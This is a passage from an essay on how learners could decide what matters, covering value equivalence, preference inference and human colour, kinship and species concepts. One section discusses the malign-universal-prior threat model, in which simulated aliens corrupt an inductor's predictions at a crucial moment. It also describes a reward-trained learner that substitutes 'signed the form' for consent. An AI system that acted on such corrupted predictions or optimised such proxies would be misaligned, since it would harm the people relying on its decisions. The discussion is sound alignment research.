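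A distortion measure still exists, but it follows from Y. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|x̃), which is the extra log loss from predicting Y with the description x̃ instead of the original x. Imagine four equally common scenes, with or without a snake and with the leaves moving or still. Let Y be whether somebody screams within a minute, with a probability of 60% if there is a snake and 1% if there isn't, whatever the leaves are doing. Merging the two snake scenes and merging the two without a snake then adds no log loss, so one bit predicts Y as well as two. If Y is instead whether the washing will be dry by noon, the best one-bit description groups the scenes by the leaves, because they show how windy it is.

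This asks much less of the outside source. It doesn't have to list any features, only to provide a record of screams alongside the video, and the method works out that snakes matter. (Cognitive scientists have since applied the same method to the colour words of human languages.)

However, what counts as relevant depends entirely on the choice of Y. Tishby and colleagues list prediction among the special cases of their principle. If Y is the whole of the video still to come, the learner is neutral again and the leaves dominate. A broad but human-centred choice such as "everything that happens to the person in the garden" isn't obviously safe either. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes the method's connection to compression under log loss, so every bit about Y counts equally. Information about a snakebite once in ten years would compete with information about what the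 person has for breakfast every day.

The bottleneck formula also leaves out the program length and running time that limit a resource-bounded learner. A variable for "snake or no snake" contains very few bits, so it takes little memory to store, but the program that recognises a snake in moving video may be long and slow. The formula also doesn't count the resources needed to learn how X and Y go together, because Tishby and colleagues assume that the user already has their joint statistics. The method defines "relevant" precisely, but it doesn't show that a small machine could find the relevant features.

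### Getting the values right

A goal can take the place of Y. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states, chooses actions and receives rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. To work out values, an agent with a model of the world can repeatedly apply the Bellman operator, which updates any estimate v by looking one step ahead:

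T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ].

Here A is the action that policy π chooses in state s, r is the reward, and S′ is the next state.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if both models give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. A model that is value equivalent to the world can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those updates.

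Suppose the estimated value of being on the garden path is 1 if the path is clear and −100 if there is a snake on it. From the present state, the chance of a snake at the next step is 1/180, γ is 0.9, and the step itself brings no reward. The update gives

0.9 × (179/180 × 1 − 1/180 × 100) ≈ 0.395.

A model that replaces all the leaves with random static but keeps the 1/180 chance of a snake also gives 0.395. A model that forecasts every leaf perfectly but has no snake gives 0.9. Log loss would be about 100 bits per frame lower for the model with perfect leaves, but only the model with static meets the value equivalence criterion.

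*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a general result about such leaves. If part of the state never affects the value of any policy under consideration, a model can give that part any behaviour without harming the agent's plans. The paper's example of a superfluous feature is the background of an image.

The choice of score matters most when the model is too small to get everything right. Grimm and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that the model with the best log loss may not be value equivalent even when another model of the same size is. The model in their proof has one adjustable number per state, the probability of staying there, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other states. The following version of the proof uses invented figures. The garden is now still and may next be still, windy or occupied by a snake.

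| | Still | Windy | Snake | Log loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true probabilities | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.94 bits |
| the small model with the best log loss | 70% | 15% | 15% | 1.18 bits |
| the small model that is right about the snake | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2.01 bits |

The model with the best log loss overestimates the probability of the snake by a factor of fifteen, so a person who relied on it might never go outside. The other model is badly wrong about the wind but right about the snake, which is enough for anyone who cares only about the snake. Grimm and colleagues also found in experiments that models fitted for value equivalence led to better decisions than models fitted by likelihood, especially when the models were small.

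*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam, 2022) combines this idea with rate-distortion theory for an agent whose world is too complex for it to represent. The agent aims for a compressed, approximately value-equivalent model. The guarantee covers either the simplest model that keeps the loss of reward below a chosen level or the best model for a given capacity. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) explains that when value equivalence is the distortion measure, the agent uses its capacity for the parts of the model it needs for planning. An importance metric should behave this way, and the outside source has to supply only a reward.

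### The cost of serving many goals

Each additional policy or function makes value equivalence harder to satisfy. For a world with S states and A actions whose rewards are already known, Grimm and colleagues show that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

S · (S · A − m · k)

adjustable numbers in the model. With 10 states and 2 actions, two policies and five functions leave at most 100. Two policies and ten functions leave none, so the only model that qualifies is a complete description of how the world moves from state to state. A learner that has to be ready for every possible goal is therefore back with the neutral learner's job of modelling everything.

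Proper value equivalence, the 2021 version, is less strict because it requires only that the model assign each policy its correct value. Many different models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them then leads to behaviour that is optimal in the real world. This guarantee requires the set of policies to include every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. If the set omits the only optimal one, the model may lead the agent to a worse policy.

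But those values all refer to one reward. If the owner of the garden stops worrying about snakes and starts collecting red leaves, the model that shows leaves as static becomes useless, though it was perfect for the old goal. A milder version of the problem occurs even when the goal stays the same. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of this kind, and *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model was poor at predicting the values of unfamiliar policies.

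This is a serious problem for learning human concepts from a reward, because people use one concept for many goals. A learner rewarded for avoiding lawsuits might develop a variable for "signed the form" and use it wherever a person would use "consented". The two would agree in nearly every case that affected its reward, but would differ when somebody asked it for advice about a friend.

The learner also has to estimate the values while learning the model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes a training method in which a model has zero error exactly when it is value equivalent for the current estimate. If the learner has never met a snake, its estimate doesn't account for snakes, so this kind of training would let its model leave them out.

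Weights also cannot make up for missing data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model that was accurate to within one part in a billion everywhere it was tested. A planner using the model still earned almost none of the available reward, because the model lacked a rare rule. Reweighting cannot recover a rule from a sample that contains no examples of it. Giving snakes a weight of 10,000, for instance, does not help a learner whose videos contain no snakes. Whoever specifies what matters may therefore also have to provide the examples.

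### Labels, feedback and text

People can also indicate what matters directly by labelling examples. The labels then serve as Y. They work well for cases like those in the training set, but a concept learned from human judgements may differ from those judgements in other cases. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes a system that studies burritos atom by atom and then builds its own. Most arrangements of atoms that roughly resemble a real burrito would probably be poisonous, and the labels don't cover them. The essay suggests staying close to the examples. If no burrito is more than 2^k times as likely to come from the machine as from ordinary cooking, the expected harm is at most 2^k times that of ordinary cooking, or eight times for k = 3. However, this restriction may prevent the machine from making anything new.

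Feedback takes less effort than labelling. Developers commonly train chatbots by showing people two responses and asking which is better. Each answer carries at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons carry at most 10,000 bits. That is probably far too little to define human wellbeing from scratch, but quite possibly enough to pick it out from concepts the learner already has. So a small amount of feedback can identify what people care about only if some other process has produced the candidate concepts.

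One such process is learning from human text. A camera in a garden records every leaf in view, but somebody writing about an afternoon there would mention a snake and few of the leaves. A learner that predicts the writing can therefore reduce its ordinary log loss substantially by modeling snakes. Its prior and score are still neutral, but the data contain an importance metric because people chose what to write down. Text has its own distortions, since people write a lot about celebrities and seldom mention that floors are solid, but it is much closer to human concerns than video is.

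The choice of universal machine could also supply human concepts. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* treats people's mental features as a programming language for Solomonoff induction, in which situations that matter to a person have short descriptions. A cook, for example, has to tell a boning knife from a filleting knife, while most people can call both of them kitchen knives, and a prisoner has to distinguish gangs that an outsider can lump together. A learner that started with such a language would favour human-relevant concepts from the beginning, but it would also inherit human blind spots. The essay warns that concepts suited to social life are unreliable elsewhere. For example, they make Thor seem simpler than Maxwell's equations, although the equations are really simpler.

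A more recent approach is to have a language model judge which tasks are interesting. *OMNI* (2023) applies this to learners that choose their own tasks. Such a learner can measure whether it is making progress on a task, but not whether the task is worth learning, so it could go on mastering small variations on stacking blocks indefinitely. OMNI uses a large pretrained model to pick out the interesting tasks from the learnable ones, on the theory that a model trained on so much human writing has absorbed the human sense of what is interesting. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also generates new tasks in program code. It compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, and the language model then judges whether the new task is, for example, surprising or worthwhile. *OMNI-EPIC* likens this to a researcher checking the literature before publishing.

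In these systems, the learner gets its idea of what matters from the people whose writing trained the judge, rather than finding it out by itself. This is useful in practice because nobody has to write a list of weights. It also gives evidence for both sides of the 2015 question. A learner with a neutral score apparently did acquire a usable notion of human interest, but it learned from data that people had already filtered by what interested them.

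### Preferences and mistakes

What a person wants is one human-relevant concept that a learner may be unable to identify, however well it predicts. Knowing what people want is useful for helping them, but they often fail to do what would get it for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves in every situation could separate the person's preferences from their errors.

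They represent the person as a reward function R, which contains the preferences, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An explanation is compatible if p(R) equals the observed behaviour, such as nearly always walking around the snake but sometimes forgetting to look. For any reward function, some planner makes the explanation compatible.

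| Planner | Reward | What the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| sensible but sometimes careless | avoiding bites | the person dislikes snakebites and makes mistakes |
| ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | nothing | the person has no preferences |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | doing exactly what the person does | the person never makes a mistake |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | doing anything else | everything the person does is a mistake |
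| the reverse of the sensible planner | being bitten | the person wants snakebites and is very bad at getting them |

The main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't remove the silly explanations, and an observer who acted on one of them could do enormous harm. Suppose the shortest program for the person's behaviour is a million bits long. No compatible explanation can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward gives the behaviour. The three explanations in the middle of the table each consist of the behaviour plus a short wrapper of perhaps 200 bits, so all three are close to the minimum. The last one adds two minus signs to the sensible explanation and is almost exactly as long.

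The sensible explanation is probably longer than the ones in the middle. It has to record how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If that takes 1,000 bits beyond the behaviour, the universal prior gives it 2^(−800) times the weight of an explanation with a 200-bit wrapper. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. It rests on evidence such as the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for reading preferences from behaviour. The argument about the minus signs is much firmer, and a tie between a preference and its opposite is a serious problem on its own.

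All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, not one designed to make the correct explanation short by someone who already knew it. Limiting computing time doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the result still holds under measures such as Levin's Kt, because an explanation that just reproduces the behaviour takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself. So with more computing time, a neutral learner would eventually stop neglecting the snake, but it still couldn't tell whether somebody wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

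The natural reply is to use labels. A learner could first build its predictive model of people and then receive examples, such as "she wanted the tea and picked up the wrong cup". It would look for what the examples have in common, as it would for chairs, and form a loose category of wanting, with some unclear cases at the edges. It would not need to separate planner from reward perfectly. Even one such example conflicts with the ideas that she has no preferences and that she never makes mistakes.

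This seems right, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what follows from behaviour and simplicity alone. The labels add information about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such information normative assumptions. They point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They hope that a few modest assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from enough data. The assumption that people have preferences and sometimes fail to satisfy them is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can satisfy it by treating the person as perfectly rational in half of all situations and indifferent in the other half.

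Looking inside the person might help too. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because her chances look good, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls because her chances look poor, she wants him to win. But somebody must first establish that some variable in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning.

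A learner that predicts human speech is in a better position than one might infer from the theorem. To predict sentences about who wanted what, it has to model how people attribute wants to each other, and that model would contain most of the normative assumptions. Simplicity still provides no reason to treat those attributions as the truth about what people want, so somebody has to add an instruction to do so, though it could be very short.

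### Importance before induction

Jessica Taylor used the term "importance metric" in another sense in a 2017 post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Her metric weights the places in the universe where an inductor might be running, according to how much influence each one has, rather than dividing a budget among things to model.

The post discusses the worry that the universal prior is malign. Some programs in the mixture simulate whole universes, and some of these universes may contain intelligent beings. Such beings could work out that people elsewhere rely on the universal prior for important decisions. They could then make their universe output data that match the real data until a crucial moment, and switch to data that serve their own ends. The researcher Paul Christiano had raised this problem earlier. One proposed solution is an inductor that treats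 itself as a physical object and infers where in the universe it is. Taylor objected that aliens could build many copies of the same inductor and feed them all the same data, perhaps on real planets that they run as zoos. An inductor on Earth would then have to conclude that it was probably in a zoo.

Weighting by influence is meant to deal with the zoos. Suppose there is one natural Earth and 999 zoo Earths. If all of them count equally, the natural one has a probability of 0.1%. If it has a million times as much influence over the universe as each zoo, weighting by influence raises its probability to 99.9%.

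Taylor was pessimistic because somebody has to decide in advance which parts of the universe are important. If the metric rates a worthless region of space as highly as a valuable one, the aliens can give their zoos control of the worthless region. Once each zoo rates as highly as the natural Earth, the natural Earth's probability is back to 0.1%. To avoid such errors, the designers would need to know a great deal about the universe, which is what they were building the inductor to learn. Taylor thought that getting the metric right "before even being able to do induction" was a pretty hard problem, and Christiano agreed. She doubted that the speed prior would solve it, since a program could reason about aliens in general terms without simulating them. One commenter questioned this, arguing that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would send.

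A comment under the post proposed a way to avoid a hand-made metric. An agent that cares about consequences and has the correct utility function will act as if it were on the natural Earth, because its choices have the largest effects there. It can think it is probably in a zoo and still behave properly. A reply in the same discussion objected that someone still has to give the agent the correct utility function. The obvious method is to have it infer the function by observing a human teacher, but aliens who can corrupt its predictions can also corrupt those about the teacher. Even without aliens, Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the inference needs assumptions that observation can't provide.

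A more cautious proposal in the discussion was that the agent learn only the teacher's short-term goals and heavily discount any period for which its surviving hypotheses disagree about what the teacher will do. Another participant thought this decent if learning such goals is enough, with some bootstrapping procedure supplying the rest.

Taylor's problem and the 2015 one are circular in the same way, because a learner needs to know what matters in order to learn well but can only find that out by learning. But the circle is much harder to escape in Taylor's problem. In the garden, someone who gives snakes too low a weight can raise it after the first bite, and nobody is looking for errors in the weights. Taylor's metric has to withstand opponents who would search for its errors and exploit them at the first prediction that mattered.

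## Are human concepts shaped by the world or by human needs?

The objection to neutral learners assumes that many human concepts are efficient only because of what people care about. If people use a concept because it matches a division in the world, a learner with no interests may also find it. Linguists and psychologists have gathered evidence on this question from words for colours, relatives, plants and animals, and from how people plan routes.

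Needs could shape concepts in two ways. They could affect which variables people track, as when a mushroom picker checks the colour of a mushroom's spores, which most people never look at. They could also move the boundary along a variable that everyone tracks, as when a nurse calls bathwater "hot" for a newborn but "warm" for an adult. If needs only affect which variables people track, a designer could direct a learner to the right ones and leave it to find the boundaries. If needs also move boundaries, the learner must have information about how bad each kind of error is along every variable.

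### Warm and cool colours

Hues blend into one another without gaps, so light provides few obvious boundaries between colours. Much of the evidence comes from the World Color Survey, which covers 110 unwritten languages. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, an average of 24 speakers of each language named 330 coloured chips one at a time.

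Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, measured how well a colour word tells a listener which colour the speaker means. They showed 80 chips to 58 Tsimane' people, who farm, hunt and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, to 20 Spanish speakers in a nearby town and to 31 English speakers in the United States. Each chip c gets the score

S(c) = Σ P(w|c) · log₂(1 / P(c|w)),

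where the sum runs over all the words w that people used for it. The score is the listener's average surprise, in bits, on learning that the speaker meant c. If everybody uses "red" for the same five chips and nothing else, each of them scores log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If everybody uses one word for 40 chips from green to blue, each of those scores 5.3 bits.

The average was 3.80 bits for English, 3.86 for Spanish and 4.88 for Tsimane'. After hearing a colour word, an English or Spanish listener was about as uncertain as if choosing among 14 or 15 equally likely chips, and a Tsimane' listener as if choosing among 29. People communicated warm colours such as red and yellow more precisely than blues and greens in all three languages and in all 110 languages of the survey.

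Gibson and colleagues think the reason is that people talk about objects more than backgrounds, and objects tend to be warm-coloured. They tested this on 20,000 photographs in which observers had marked the most noticeable objects. The more often a colour appeared in objects rather than backgrounds, the lower its surprise score, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.57 in the three languages.

In another experiment, 28 Tsimane' and 29 English speakers named pairs of objects that differed only in colour, such as a yellow cup followed by a red one. The Tsimane' used colour words much less often than the English speakers, but they used them more for cups, combs and other manufactured objects than for fruit and vegetables. Manufactured objects are often identical except for their colour, which makes a colour word more useful. The Tsimane' also have a large vocabulary for plants, which may reduce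 their need for colour words.

The experiment with cups is good evidence that needs affect how much attention people pay to a variable. The evidence that needs move boundaries is weaker, because warm colours may simply be easier to tell apart. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colour and emotion, reports that people notice smaller physical differences between warm samples than between cool ones. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, responded to Gibson and colleagues by arguing that both perception and communicative need play a role. Gibson and colleagues accept that cause and effect could run the other way, with fruits evolving warm colours because the primates that spread their seeds already noticed those colours.

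### What the need distribution does

Separating need from perception requires a model that includes both. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) built one in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* using the information bottleneck, which keeps what a signal reveals about a chosen second variable. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind, slightly blurred because perception is imprecise, and says a word. An efficient vocabulary gives the listener as much information as possible about the colour for a given number of bits per word.

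The need distribution is an importance metric for colours. It gives the probability that a speaker will have to communicate each colour. The model averages over this distribution, so a misunderstanding about a colour people mention twice as often counts twice as much.

Need can move the boundary between two words, as in this small example with invented numbers. A language has two words for six equally spaced shades, numbered 1 to 6 from red to blue. The listener guesses the average of the shades a word covers, weighted by need, meaning how often people mention each shade. Error is measured as the squared distance between the guess and the shade meant. If people mention all six equally often, the best boundary is between shades 3 and 4. If they mention each of the three reddest shades more than five times as often as each of the others, the best boundary is between 2 and 3. The word for the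 redder shades then tells the listener more because it covers fewer shades.

Zaslavsky and colleagues had no record of what speakers of the survey languages talk about, so they inferred need from the colour names. For each language, they looked for the most even distribution of need that still made colours easy to guess from the words, then averaged these distributions across languages. They repeated the analysis with equal need for every colour and with need based on the photographs that Gibson and colleagues used. In the following table, loss is the distance from the best possible trade-off, and mismatch runs from 0 (identical to the model's best naming system) to 1 (unrelated to it).

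| Source of the need distribution | Loss of efficiency (bits) | Mismatch with the best system |
|---|---|---|
| inferred from colour names | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| equal for all colours | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| objects in photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Languages come fairly close to the limit even when the model treats all colours as equally needed. For comparison, 1,800 randomly generated naming systems lost an average of 0.36 bits under the same assumption. Zaslavsky and colleagues also made 39 altered versions of each language's naming system by shifting its colour names around the circle of hues. Again with equal need, the real version was the most efficient for 98% of languages. Since differences in need can't explain this result, the shape of human colour space must strongly influence where the boundaries fall.

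But equal need predicts the actual categories poorly. Its mismatch of 0.39 is not much better than the 0.47 of the random systems, whereas the inferred needs reduce the mismatch for real languages to 0.18. This is weaker evidence that need moves boundaries than it looks, because the needs were inferred from colour names. Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the needs on languages they had not used to estimate them, which guards against overfitting but doesn't show that the estimates measure need. An error in the model of perception that affects all languages would also show up as a "need" that all languages share.

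The estimate from photographs doesn't depend on colour names, and it does no better than assuming equal need. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that this is because it gives too much weight to warm colours and too little to black and white. Their explanation is reasonable, but the case for need then depends on the inferred distribution.

The model is also clearly wrong in predicting that yellow will be among the first colours to get its own category. Languages with few colour words have categories for black, white and red. The model makes the same mistake when all colours are treated as equally needed, so Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute it to the uneven spacing of the chips in colour space.

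Differences between languages are easier to explain. The model gives every language the same need distribution and varies only β, the weight given to accuracy relative to simplicity. Small changes in β account for much of the variation. As β increases, new categories appear in roughly the order that the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969. So languages seem to differ mainly in how finely they divide colours, and much less in where they divide them.

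Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, inferred a separate need distribution for each of 130 languages. The inferred need was 30 times as high for some regions of colour space as for others, and was highest for the colours of noticeable objects, including the ripe fruit that primates eat. They also used their estimates to predict which word covers which colour chips, and checked the predictions against data they had not used in the fit. This gives the inferred needs more independent support than they have in the earlier model, although they still come from data about language.

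Another approach assumes a purpose for colour categories instead of using colour names. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* examines how to divide colours so that the colour of something in a photograph best indicates which of 91 kinds of object it is. It reports some success in recovering the colour classes of human languages, as well as several shortcomings. Full success would show that a single, fairly modest purpose can produce human-like boundaries, but not that people need colours for this purpose more than for others.

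### Few words, familiar boundaries

The Hadza of Tanzania are a useful test because they share few colour words. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average person named only about half of 23 coloured tiles. "Don't know" was the most common answer, and people used about eight different words for each tile. But when one person used the same word for a group of tiles, 74% of the time the whole group fell within one of the colour categories common to the world's languages.

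If everyday needs determined the boundaries between colours, people who make little use of colour words, such as the Hadza, should put those boundaries in less familiar places. The Hadza results suggest that needs mostly determine how many colour words a community agrees on. The result would be stronger if it allowed for the number of tiles in each group, since two similar tiles will often fall within a common category by chance.

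In the experiments in Carr (2019), *Induction and interaction in the evolution of language and conceptual structure*, volunteers learned an invented system of categories, and each volunteer's answers became the next volunteer's lesson. The categories became simpler over the generations, until they could express only a few distinctions. When volunteers also had to use the categories to communicate with each other, the languages kept more distinctions and developed structured words to express them. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) likewise combines learning and communication to explain efficient colour naming.

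A preference for simplicity alone wiped out useful distinctions in this experiment, but that is weak evidence against neutral learners. Each volunteer saw only the previous volunteer's answers, so a distinction that one person lost was gone for good. A learner that observes the world will keep encountering the distinction, and will learn it if doing so saves enough bits.

### Whose colour space?

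In the colour models, perception accounts for whatever need does not explain, but human perception isn't the same as the structure of the world. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured distances between colours in CIELAB, a space designed so that the distance between nearby colours matches how different they look to people. An animal with different receptors in its eyes would need a different space. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* traces a shared two-way division of colours to contrasts between signals from cone cells in the eye that respond to different ranges of light.

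In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine noted that people rely heavily on colour when judging how alike two things are, although colour has little importance in physics. Quine thought that humans inherit their standards of similarity, and that natural selection favoured standards that helped their ancestors find food and avoid danger. If so, some of the effects attributed to perception in the models come from those ancestors' needs. A neutral learner could still pick up these effects, because ordinary cameras record light in three channels chosen to suit human eyes.

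Researchers also disagree about whether eyesight or cultural needs explain why many languages have one word for green and blue. Linguists call this word "grue", in a different sense from Goodman's. One theory is that strong sunlight yellows the lens over a lifetime and makes blue harder to see. Critics object that the brain corrects for a yellowed lens, and they consider a culture's needs a simpler explanation. Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023) answer these critics in *Reply to: Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages*.

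Similarity can be defined without reference to anyone's senses or needs. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Vitányi (2018) define the distance between two things as the length of the shortest program that turns a description of either into a description of the other. They prove that for most pairs of complex things, the chance of confusing the two falls exponentially with this distance. The psychologist Roger Shepard had found the same pattern when people confused speech sounds or circles of different sizes, and when people and pigeons confused hues.

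This measure suits a neutral learner, but two things are close under it if any simple computation relates them. A photograph and its negative are almost identical because a very short program swaps light and dark, but people find a familiar face much harder to recognise in a negative. The measure therefore includes the similarities people notice along with a great many others, and a learner with limited computing power would still have to choose between them.

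### Relatives

Kinship is a better test of whether the world's structure shapes concepts, because parentage is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on human eyesight. Languages group relatives differently. English uses "uncle" for both a mother's brother and a father's brother, while many languages have separate words for them, and some use one word for a father and his brother.

Charles Kemp and Terry Regier (2012), in *Kinship Categories Across Languages Reflect General Communicative Principles*, compared the kinship terms of 487 languages with a large number of hypothetical systems. They scored each system on its complexity and on how uncertain it leaves a listener about which relative the speaker means. The real systems came close to the best possible trade-off between the two. Kemp and Regier estimated how often people need to refer to each relative from how often English and German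 texts mention them, so confusion about a mother counted more than confusion about a great-uncle.

The measure of complexity is close to the program length that Solomonoff induction uses. As Mollica (2024), in *A note on complexity in efficient communication analyses of semantic typology*, explains, it is the length of the shortest definition in a logical language that has terms for basic family relations. "Brother" means a male who shares a parent with you:

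parent(z, x) and parent(z, y) and male(y).

Here z is the parent, x is you and y is your brother. A definition that also required z to be female would be longer. Results about near-optimal systems should carry over to any other language that can express the same categories. But the choice of language, like the choice of universal machine, can change which of two particular concepts is simpler.

Kemp and Regier's study gives more support to the claim that needs determine which variables concepts use than to the claim that needs determine where the boundaries between concepts fall. Its logical language starts with parentage and sex, so the researchers had already selected the variables that matter. Blood group is as objective as parentage and also passes down through families, but no ordinary kinship term refers to it, presumably because nobody inherited land or arranged a marriage on that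 basis. Within the variables the researchers chose, need favours precise words for close relatives. They applied the same need estimates to all the languages, so their results cannot show whether a society that relies more on uncles distinguishes more kinds of uncle.

### Plants and animals

The best evidence that the world shapes human concepts comes from names for living things. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in the mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s, found that local people had 136 names for the 137 species he distinguished. They had no contact with scientific taxonomy, and their reasons for hunting birds were different from his.

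Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven made a much larger comparison, using the plant categories of Tzeltal-speaking Maya farmers in southern Mexico. Of 471 basic categories, 291 (62%) matched a single botanical species, 163 covered more than one species, and 17 covered only part of a species. Many of the named plants had no known use, and Berlin concluded that people name living things largely because the differences between them are conspicuous.

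People who live far apart also group species in similar ways. The anthropologist Scott Atran and a group of psychologists asked Itza' Maya in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort the mammals of their own regions. Both groups' classifications resembled the scientific one, though the students gave more weight to size and the Itza' to where the animals live.

The six shades suggest why people agree more on species names than on colour names. Suppose the six points are individual animals, and we move points 4 to 6 seven steps further away, so that the two groups of three are separate species. When the shades were evenly spaced, need could move the boundary if people mentioned each of the first three more than five times as often as each of the others. With the gap between the species, they would have to mention each of the first three more than 159 times as often. Few needs would produce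 so large a difference, so people with quite different interests will put the boundary in the same place.

The philosopher Richard Boyd described a natural kind as a cluster of properties that occur together because some process keeps them together. Robins have similar songs, nests and diets because they inherit these traits from other robins and rarely breed with other species. Knowing that a bird is a robin therefore helps predict many of its other properties, much as knowing a natural latent does. A neutral learner would benefit from storing such a category even if it assigns no special importance to birds.

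Needs still affect how much detail people want. Most of the 17 Tzeltal categories that divided a species were for important crops. Eugene Hunn, an anthropologist who also worked with Tzeltal speakers, found that they distinguished more than a dozen kinds of caterpillar, some of which they ate or had to keep off their crops. They had almost no names for different kinds of adult butterfly, although the butterflies are at least as easy to tell apart. They named the kinds that mattered to them, but the kinds of caterpillar they named are real. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the colour model to animals and finds that the order in which languages tend to add animal categories partly follows the efficient limit. This order is also a matter of how much detail people want.

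Experts who work with the same species for different reasons group them differently. In 1997, Douglas Medin and colleagues asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers from the Chicago area to sort the names of 48 kinds of tree. The taxonomists followed the scientific classification. Landscapers tended to group trees by their use in a design, and maintenance workers mostly by their appearance, with a separate group for troublesome "weed trees". But when asked which trees were likely to share a disease, the landscapers reasoned from biological relationships instead of their own groups. They evidently knew both classifications and used the one that suited the question.

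The experiment is clear evidence that people's interests determine which variables matter. But the cards already had species names on them, so the experiment could not have shown that interests change where people draw the boundaries between species.

According to the philosopher John Dupré, we should expect such results because the world has many real divisions. Botanists once put onions and garlic in the lily family, but no cook would sort them with garden lilies. Dupré considers the cook's classification as real as the botanist's because both depend on actual differences between plants. Boyd, too, thought that a field's natural kinds depend partly on what its researchers are trying to explain. If they are right, the world can limit which concepts are good and still leave far more good concepts than a learner has the resources to learn.

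Living things may be an unusually favourable case for neutral learners, because there are gaps between species and few of the concepts in the 2015 discussion have similar gaps. Pressure to sign a contract, for example, ranges by degrees from a hint to a threat at gunpoint, and the legal age of sexual consent differs between countries. A learner could represent pressure and age accurately without having any reason to draw the line where a particular society does.

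### Obstacles on a route

Needs can also affect which variables a person considers within a few seconds. Icard (2014) observes in *The Algorithmic Mind* that endless conclusions follow from anything a person knows, and proposes that the ones worth drawing are those that serve the person's goals. For example, a waiter who has served two of three customers works out who ordered the third dish, though the same facts support many other conclusions.

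Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, tested a similar idea with mazes. Volunteers saw a grid containing several obstacles, planned a route to a goal, and later reported how aware of each obstacle they had been. In other versions, they had to remember where the obstacles were, or uncover them with the mouse while planning. The theory gives each simplified picture of the maze the value

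usefulness of the resulting plan − cost of keeping the picture in mind.

In an invented example, a walk home takes 10 steps if you plan around a hedge that blocks the direct route and 16 if you forget the hedge. Remembering a pond off to one side doesn't change the number of steps. You lose one point for each step and one for each obstacle you keep in mind.

| Obstacles in mind | Steps | Total cost |
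|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 16 |
| hedge | 10 | 11 |
| pond | 16 | 17 |
| both | 10 | 12 |

The best picture for planning a route includes the hedge, which affects the plan, and leaves out the pond, which doesn't. Ho and colleagues found that people were more aware of obstacles that affected their plans, and that the obstacles' closeness to the route did not fully explain this.

This is direct evidence that people with limited attention use their goals to decide what to represent. But it concerns attention more than how people form concepts, since everyone in the experiment already knew what an obstacle was. The goal determined whether people represented a block, but not where the block's edges were. The theory is also circular in the same way as bootstrapping, since people would have to consider the pond to calculate that it is irrelevant.

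### What would decide it

A decisive study of colour would measure need without using colour names. Researchers could record what people in several communities talk about, measure the colours of those things, and use each community's needs to predict the colour boundaries in its language. If needs move boundaries, a community's own needs should predict them better than another community's needs or equal needs for all colours. If perception fixes the boundaries, another community's needs should predict them just as well, and a greater need for colour should only lead to more words. Existing studies cannot settle this because they either infer needs from language or use the same photographs for every community.

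A laboratory experiment could control the needs directly. Pairs of volunteers would invent words for a row of unfamiliar shapes and earn more for being understood when describing shapes at one end. If needs move the boundaries between words, the boundaries should shift towards the better-paid end when the shapes change gradually along the row, and shift back when the experimenters reverse the payments. They should hardly move when the row has a wide gap between neighbouring shapes. If the boundaries didn't move even when the shapes changed gradually, that would seriously weaken the case that needs shape concepts.

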